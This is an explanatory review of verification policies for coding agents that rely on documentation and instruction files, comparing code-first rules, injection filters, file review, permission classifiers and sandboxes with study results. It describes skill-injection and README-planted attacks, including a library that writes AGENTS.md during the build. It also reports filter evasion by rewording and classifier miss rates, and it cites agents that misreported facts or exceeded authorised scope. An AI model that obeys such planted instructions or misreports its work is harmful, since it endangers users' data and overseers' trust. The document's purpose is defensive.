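An inconsistency that a tool correctly flags may still be harmless. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, such as conflicts between a skill's instructions and its scripts. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one.

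They then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency. Three models attempted every task three times with the original skill and three times with a corrected one, which gave 441 pairs of runs. The table shows the results with the original skill.

| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the error and failed | 44 | 35 | 18 |
| Met the error and recovered | 40 | 33 | 82 |
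| Failed with either version | 40 | 43 | 20 |
| Avoided the error or was unaffected | 23 | 36 | 27 |

Agents followed the error and failed in 97 of the 441 pairs (22%), and recovered in 155. The tasks steered agents towards the error, so the failure rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But the 97 failures don't include all the harm, because in 38 of the 103 pairs where the agent failed with both versions of the skill, it passed more checks with the corrected one.

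These results suggest how many alerts a team could safely leave for later. If 75% of alerts are right, as READU's were, and 22% of real errors make an agent fail, then the number of harmful errors per 100 alerts is

100 × 0.75 × 0.22 ≈ 17

This figure is rough because it combines results for different kinds of document, but it does suggest that ranking alerts is more useful than counting them. Documentation that promised something the code didn't do was the most harmful type in the study, accounting for 41 of the 97 failures. Fan and colleagues recommend checking for these promises first. Corrections need testing too, because in 28 pairs the agent failed more of the relevant checks with the corrected skill.

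### Statements with nothing to check against

Much of what documentation tells an agent cannot be checked against the code. For example, a design note may say that the team chose a database because the previous one lost data, or a runbook may advise waiting ten minutes before restarting a server. Testing the code cannot refute either statement or show whether the team still wants a rule, so the lack of an alert is not evidence that such statements are correct.

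Checkers also don't detect malice when the document and the code agree. If an attacker publishes a harmful package with an accurate setup guide, every path in the guide exists and every command works. READU's outside check can establish that a package exists, but a lookalike package would pass that check too.

Some checkers run the commands they find in documents, so an attacker could use them to run harmful commands. A team that uses such a checker on outside contributions needs to run it in an isolated environment without passwords or access keys.

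## Verification policies for agents and the evidence for them

A verification policy is a rule for what an agent must check before it acts on a statement in a document. Researchers and harness makers have proposed several, and each fails on some kind of statement that another handles.

### Giving the code precedence

Xu and Wu tested the simplest policy, a one-sentence instruction to follow the code when documentation disagrees with it and to report the mismatch. Agents given this instruction followed the code in about nine out of ten choices. Xu and Wu recommend that harness makers include it in their system prompts so that every user gets it automatically.

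That goes further than their evidence, because the file was the outdated source in all 40 of their projects. A rule in the system prompt would also apply to projects where the code is outdated. In the project that was removing the MUI library, for example, an agent that follows existing code may add another import. Agents in the web-endpoint experiment almost always adopted a new convention when a written rule took precedence over the old code, and a general code-first rule could prevent that.

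A project could protect its migration rule by stating that the rule takes precedence over old code. The agent would then have two conflicting instructions about priority, and nobody seems to have tested which one it follows. Anthropic says that when a user's rules conflict with a project's rules in Claude Code, neither set overrides the other and Claude may follow either.

The code can also be wrong rather than old. In the Bogus library, the documentation was right and the method crashed, so an agent that always trusts the code over the documentation might rewrite the correct description and leave the crash unfixed.

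Checking documentation against the code also gives no protection when an attacker controls the code. Someone who publishes a hostile repository writes both the README and the program, and can make them agree. Comparing two sources helps only if the same person couldn't have falsified both.

Asking the agent to report mismatches limits some of this harm. If an agent sets aside a migration rule and says so, a developer who reads the reply can correct the mistake, but in an unattended run the correction may come much later.

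### Separating descriptions from rules

The migration objection concerns rules, so a narrower policy could give the code precedence only over descriptions. Xu and Wu's advice to model makers is closer to this. They suggest training models to check descriptions against the code while still following rules such as "run the tests before you commit". An instruction file could express the same idea like this:

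```
If a statement about how the project works disagrees
with the code, rely on the code. If a rule covers how to
write new code, follow it even where older code differs.
Report both kinds of mismatch.
```

This wording is untested, and it leaves unclear how to treat lines such as "Log with print()", which are both a description and a rule. If the description is false, the rule is in doubt but not refuted.

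The project's history often helps an agent tell a stale line of documentation from a migration rule, because code that contradicts a stale line was written after it, while code that contradicts a migration rule was usually written before it.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares each proposed rule with the current code, looks for counterexamples and searches the repository's history for answers to specific questions. It sends a rule to review if required evidence is missing. But counterexamples in the current code can lead it to reject a rule, and a migration rule has them from its first day because existing code still follows the old pattern. The history search therefore matters most for newly adopted rules.

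### Why the most useful lines are hard to check

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested when a description of code helps an agent. They built three small codebases in which the intended behaviour was missing from the code. One checks a user's permissions by applying the first matching rule in a list. Its description said instead that the rule with the highest priority should decide, and that a refusal should override a permission of equal priority. The agent, a small Gemini model, had to add a method that followed the intended behaviour. It failed all three attempts on each codebase without the description and passed all three with it. When a description restated a readable file of 423 lines, the agent succeeded with or without it.

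Arman and Molybog then tried descriptions on real bug reports. With the source file withheld, the agent's code passed 8% of the tests on average from the bug report alone and 71% with their best descriptions. With the source available, the benefit disappeared. On 58 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 with the bug report alone and 29 with a short description added, a difference that could easily be chance. On 15 tasks from the Django project, a stronger model solved 9 with the bug report alone, 8 with a short description and 4 with a full-length one. They think the full-length description prompted the agent to rewrite files that needed only a small edit.

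The positive result comes from tests on three invented codebases with one weak model. The negative result has broader support, although the largest test excluded 41 of its 99 tasks, mostly because an agent produced no usable edit in at least one condition. Together, the results suggest that documentation helps when it gives the agent information it can't get from the code.

That is a problem for any policy that relies on comparing documentation with code. In the access-control example, the useful description contradicts the code's behavior, so an agent that gives the code precedence would disregard the only statement that lets it do the task. Arman and Molybog also gave the agent documentation from OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation from code. This documentation accurately described the program as applying rules in list order, and the agent failed all four attempts.

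*Code-QA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software projects, similarly treats names, imports and control flow as recoverable from the code, and design rationale as dependent on documentation. Claude Code's `/doctor` checkup makes the same distinction when it proposes cuts to a CLAUDE.md file. According to Anthropic, it removes folder layouts, dependency lists and overviews that Claude can derive from the project, and keeps pitfalls, rationale and unusual conventions. These cuts are sensible because the removed lines add little and can go stale. But those lines are also the easiest to check, so a well-trimmed file is mostly statements that an agent has to take on trust.

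Some lines avoid the difficulty because the information in them is hard to discover but easy to test. For example, an agent may need several calls to find the right test command for a group of tests, but only one to try it.

### Checking in proportion to the harm

Checking every line would waste most of the effort, since most lines are right. Suppose that a line is false with probability *p*, that acting on it when it is false costs *H*, and that a reliable check costs *c*. The check is worth making when

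*p* × *H* > *c*

An estimated 2.2% of paths in instruction files are wrong. If checking a path takes one tool call, the check is worthwhile when the mistake would waste more than 1 ÷ 0.022, or about 45 calls. A wrong folder name usually wastes only a few calls, so the agent should use the name without checking it. Deleting the wrong database is far worse than losing 45 calls, so the agent should first run the query that shows which server is the standby.

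The value of *p* changes during a session. Once an agent has opened four modules that use `logging`, a line telling it to use `print` is much more likely to be out of date than the average line. An average error rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who chooses where to put the false line. Checking is safer before any action that can't be undone, however reliable the document has been.

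No experiment seems to have compared this graded policy with checking everything or checking nothing, but harness makers already apply the principle. OpenAI says it lets its own developers move quickly on low-risk actions and makes higher-risk ones explicit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode, and it receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

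A check helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports a test in which all 122 labels that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond the authorised scope.

Agents can also verify their work without checking the documentation it relies on. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a command as verification only if the agent runs it after producing a candidate solution. An agent could score well by this definition while basing all its work on a false line of documentation that it never checked.

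### Treating retrieved text as information

Another policy lets the agent use facts from a retrieved document but gives the document's instructions no authority. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, is meant to do this by assigning every instruction a level of authority. When a web page contains an unrelated command, the agent can ignore it with little effect on its task. The policy has limits when the user has asked the agent to follow a README, because the README's steps are then part of the task.

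The policy also does not establish whether the information is true. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) says that instruction priority "cannot make a factual statement true". An attacker can exploit this by giving the agent a plausible reason to act instead of ordering it to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people.

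A team can rely less on the agent's judgement by having a second model remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads the text. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* on skills, which developers often download from strangers. They used 48 planted instructions in 139 combinations with ordinary tasks. One version of the filter cleaned files as the agent requested them, and the other rewrote all the files beforehand. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

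| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0%, 80.0% | 52.5%, 88.0% | 12.2%, 72.0% |
| General security policy in the system prompt | 26.6%, 81.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0%, 83.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Filter when the agent requests a file | 12.9%, 82.8% | 2.9%, 83.8% | 2.9%, 66.0% |
| Files rewritten beforehand | 7.2%, 87.0% | 5.0%, 81.0% | 2.9%, 67.0% |

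The warning relied on advance knowledge of the attack, which a real defender would not have, yet the agent still carried out nearly a quarter of the planted instructions. Filtering worked better, but it reduced task completion by 4 to 7 points with DeepSeek and Nemotron.

Rewording the attacks weakened both filters. Of 43 combinations chosen because they were vulnerable, at least one version of the attack succeeded on 81.4% with no filter, 39.5% when the second model had rewritten the files beforehand, and 18.6% when it filtered each request. With the original wording alone, the attack succeeded on 9.3% with either filter.

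The filter on requests failed most often when the agent requested a skill's complete documentation at once. Rewriting the documentation beforehand sometimes removed useful content, and the presentation skill lost about half of its text. Fujinuma and colleagues also point out that the filter reads each file without information about the user's task. It therefore can't determine whether the user wanted a step that uploads a file, and it would have no basis for flagging an outdated line written in good faith.

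### Provenance and review of instruction files

Instruction files need a different defence, because the harness gives them the user's authority. A team can require changes to AGENTS.md to pass the same review as changes to the code. This takes reviewers some time but makes it harder for an outsider to insert a command unnoticed. Review doesn't keep the file accurate, since an approved line can soon become outdated.

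The attack in NVIDIA's demonstration bypassed the policy in another way. The malicious library wrote AGENTS.md during the build, and no reviewer saw the file. The attack worked even though the agent had no internet access in that test, because the agent only had to change the project's code.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, restricting which programs can write to instruction files, and raising an alert when those files change unexpectedly. Codex already makes some folders in a project read-only. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` as read-only, but not AGENTS.md.

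A harness could go further and load only the version of the file that reviewers had accepted, as Anthropic's Code Review service does with REVIEW.md. A developer who edits the file locally would then have to approve the difference. Tying loading to review matters because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains, a review that records a rejection but leaves the action possible is only advice.

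Age is easier to record. Claude Code stores when Claude wrote each of its memory notes, so the user and the model can see how old a note is. This helps an agent decide which notes to check, but a note's age doesn't determine whether it is correct.

### Permission and isolation

An agent may still believe a false or hostile line despite the other precautions. Soldani notes that a line in CLAUDE.md is only advice to the agent, whereas the harness enforces permission rules and the operating system enforces a sandbox. A sandbox restricts which files a program can change and which servers it can reach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also recommends that organisations deploying agents use sandboxes and give each agent only the access it needs.

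Asking a person for permission often fails to stop dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so the gap between people and the classifier may be smaller in real work. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual actions, which suggests that people judge better when they get fewer and larger questions.

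Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run without approval, which lets an agent run almost anything.

Claude Code's classifier is well suited to guarding against false documents. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent opened. A persuasive README therefore can't influence the classifier directly. If a retrieved file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier judges only whether the user wanted that transfer. However, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md in a user message, and Anthropic's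 account doesn't explain whether the classifier would treat a planted instruction there as the user's consent.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One of its exceptions allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists, so a false package name in that list could get through.

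OpenAI's equivalent reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer rejected 7 of the other 720. The reviewer caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections aimed at running outside code or sending data out, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it. Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

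Isolation limits how far damage can spread beyond the project, but it doesn't prevent damage inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that a sandbox leaves a successful injection "fully isolated". That claim is reasonable for passwords stored elsewhere on the machine but too strong for the project's own code, where NVIDIA's five-minute delay would have stayed until someone merged it. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from following an outdated convention, because writing `print` instead of `logging` is an ordinary edit.

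The order of steps matters too. Codex's cloud version installs dependencies with network access and the user's secrets available, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a planted instruction that the agent reads later, but not from a lookalike package that the setup script installs.

### Reporting and repairing

A false line keeps wasting time until someone corrects it, and agents seldom prompt a correction unless asked. Xu and Wu's sentence shows that asking works, though it gives the developer a few more lines to read.

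Letting an agent repair documentation is riskier than having it report problems. An agent that changes a migration rule to match the old code removes the only record of the team's decision, and agents that freely edit their own instruction files give attackers a way to plant rules there. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command avoids these risks by listing missing files, missing commands and contradictions, then waiting for the user to agree before changing anything.

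Anthropic also advises teams to delete stale lines every quarter because "outdated instructions are worse than none", and to leave out aspirational rules that the team doesn't follow. The first recommendation fits the evidence on individual lines, but not the evidence on whole files that are mostly right. The second needs care because code can break a rule that the team is acting on, as it did with the MUI rule.

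### Comparing the policies

The table shows what each policy can do about three kinds of bad documentation line and how it affects a migration rule that the agent should follow.

| Policy | Stale description | Injected falsehood | Planted instruction | Sound migration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code takes precedence | Corrects it | Corrects it if the attacker left the code alone | Little effect | Defeats it |
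| Check in proportion to harm | Corrects it if contrary evidence exists | Same | Little effect | Preserves it if the agent reads the history |
| Retrieved text has no authority | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the agent sees it as outside the task | No effect in an instruction file |
| Review of instruction files | Misses later drift | Can stop it before loading | Can stop it before loading | Preserves it |
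| Permission and isolation | Limits serious damage | Limits serious damage | Limits serious damage | No effect |
| Report and propose repairs | Helps later sessions | Helps later sessions | Warns the user, perhaps too late | Can damage it if nobody reviews the repair |

### A decision procedure

Since no single policy covers every column, an agent and its harness could combine them. For each line that the agent is about to use, the procedure would be:

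1. Work out what action the line leads to. If the task doesn't need that action, leave the line alone.
2. If the action could destroy data, send it outside, change who has access or run unfamiliar code, isolate it or get permission, whoever wrote the line. Check the current state first if a read-only command can show it.
3. If the line is a command in a retrieved document, follow it only as far as the user's request covers it.
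4. Separate what the line claims about the project from what it asks the agent to do.
5. Check the claim if contrary evidence has appeared or if a mistake would cost more than the check. If the claim is false, rely on what the code or the live system shows.
6. Follow a rule about new code even where older code differs. The exception is a rule that the code once matched and later moved away from, in which case follow the code. If the history doesn't settle the matter, ask the user, or make the choice that is easiest to reverse.
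7. Report the mismatch with the evidence, and propose a correction for someone to review.

The harness has to enforce step 2, because a warning in the prompt doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The other steps depend on the model's judgement. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Step | What researchers or makers have tested | What is only argued for |
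|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignore unneeded lines | Agents ignored an outdated location that their tasks didn't need | Deciding this deliberately for every line |
| 2. Isolate or ask | Classifiers blocked most dangerous actions in makers' own tests | Protection against a false runbook step |
| 3. Limit retrieved commands | Agents resist some attacks, and filters stop more | Judging which setup steps the request covers |
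| 4. Separate claims from rules | No direct test with agents at work | The whole step |
| 5. Check claims | A code-first sentence corrected outdated conventions | Adjusting the effort to the likely harm |
| 6. Keep migration rules | Agents followed new rules that had stated priority | Using history to choose between rule and code |
| 7. Report and propose | Agents reported conflicts when asked | Whether teams then correct the file |

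### Four lines run through the procedure

The test command in pyflow's instruction file, `pytest tests/ifds`, is out of date because the folder has moved. Running tests executes the project's code, so step 2 calls for a sandbox in an unfamiliar repository. In a trusted repository, the agent should just run the command, because a separate check would take as much work. It must preserve pytest's exit code, which would show that no tests ran. The agent then finds the new folder, runs the tests there and proposes a one-line correction to the instruction file. Agents in the pyflow experiment nearly always recovered this way, but nobody has tested the effect of preserving the exit code.

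**An outdated coding convention.** The parcel-tracking file contains "Log with print()", but every module uses `logging`. The action is harmless, so steps 2 and 3 don't apply. The agent separates the claim from the rule and finds the claim false. The history shows that the modules switched from `print` to `logging` after the team wrote the line, so the agent uses `logging` and reports the conflict. Xu and Wu's experiment supports the final choice, but their agents were told which source to follow and didn't have to work it out from the history.

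**A migration rule.** A file forbids new imports of MUI because the team is removing it, but the code still has 74 MUI imports. Under a plain code-first policy, an agent would treat those imports as the convention. Under step 6, the agent sees that the code already had MUI imports when the team wrote the rule, and that their number has been falling. It follows the rule in its new code and leaves the old imports for the team to convert. Agents can do this reliably when the rule states its priority. It is unknown whether they would recognise a migration from the history alone, and the history is weaker evidence for a rule like the `encoding/json` ban, where the number of old imports hasn't fallen.

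**A setup instruction that sends data elsewhere.** Suppose a README has seven installation instructions, and the last uploads a settings file to an outside server. The code may contain nothing that contradicts it, so trusting the code over the README doesn't help. Under Step 2, the harness blocks the upload or asks the user about it, naming the file and the server, before the agent has to decide whether the author is honest. The user's request to install the project covers the first six instructions but doesn't clearly cover uploading the file, so the agent completes those six and reports the seventh. If the upload is a genuine part of registration, the user can approve it.

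In one case, a container that blocked network traffic stopped OpenDevin from sending out a private file. Anthropic's classifier caught most artificial attempts to send data out, but the test didn't use setup guides like this one. If the harness asks a person for approval instead, the protection depends on that person reading the server's name first.
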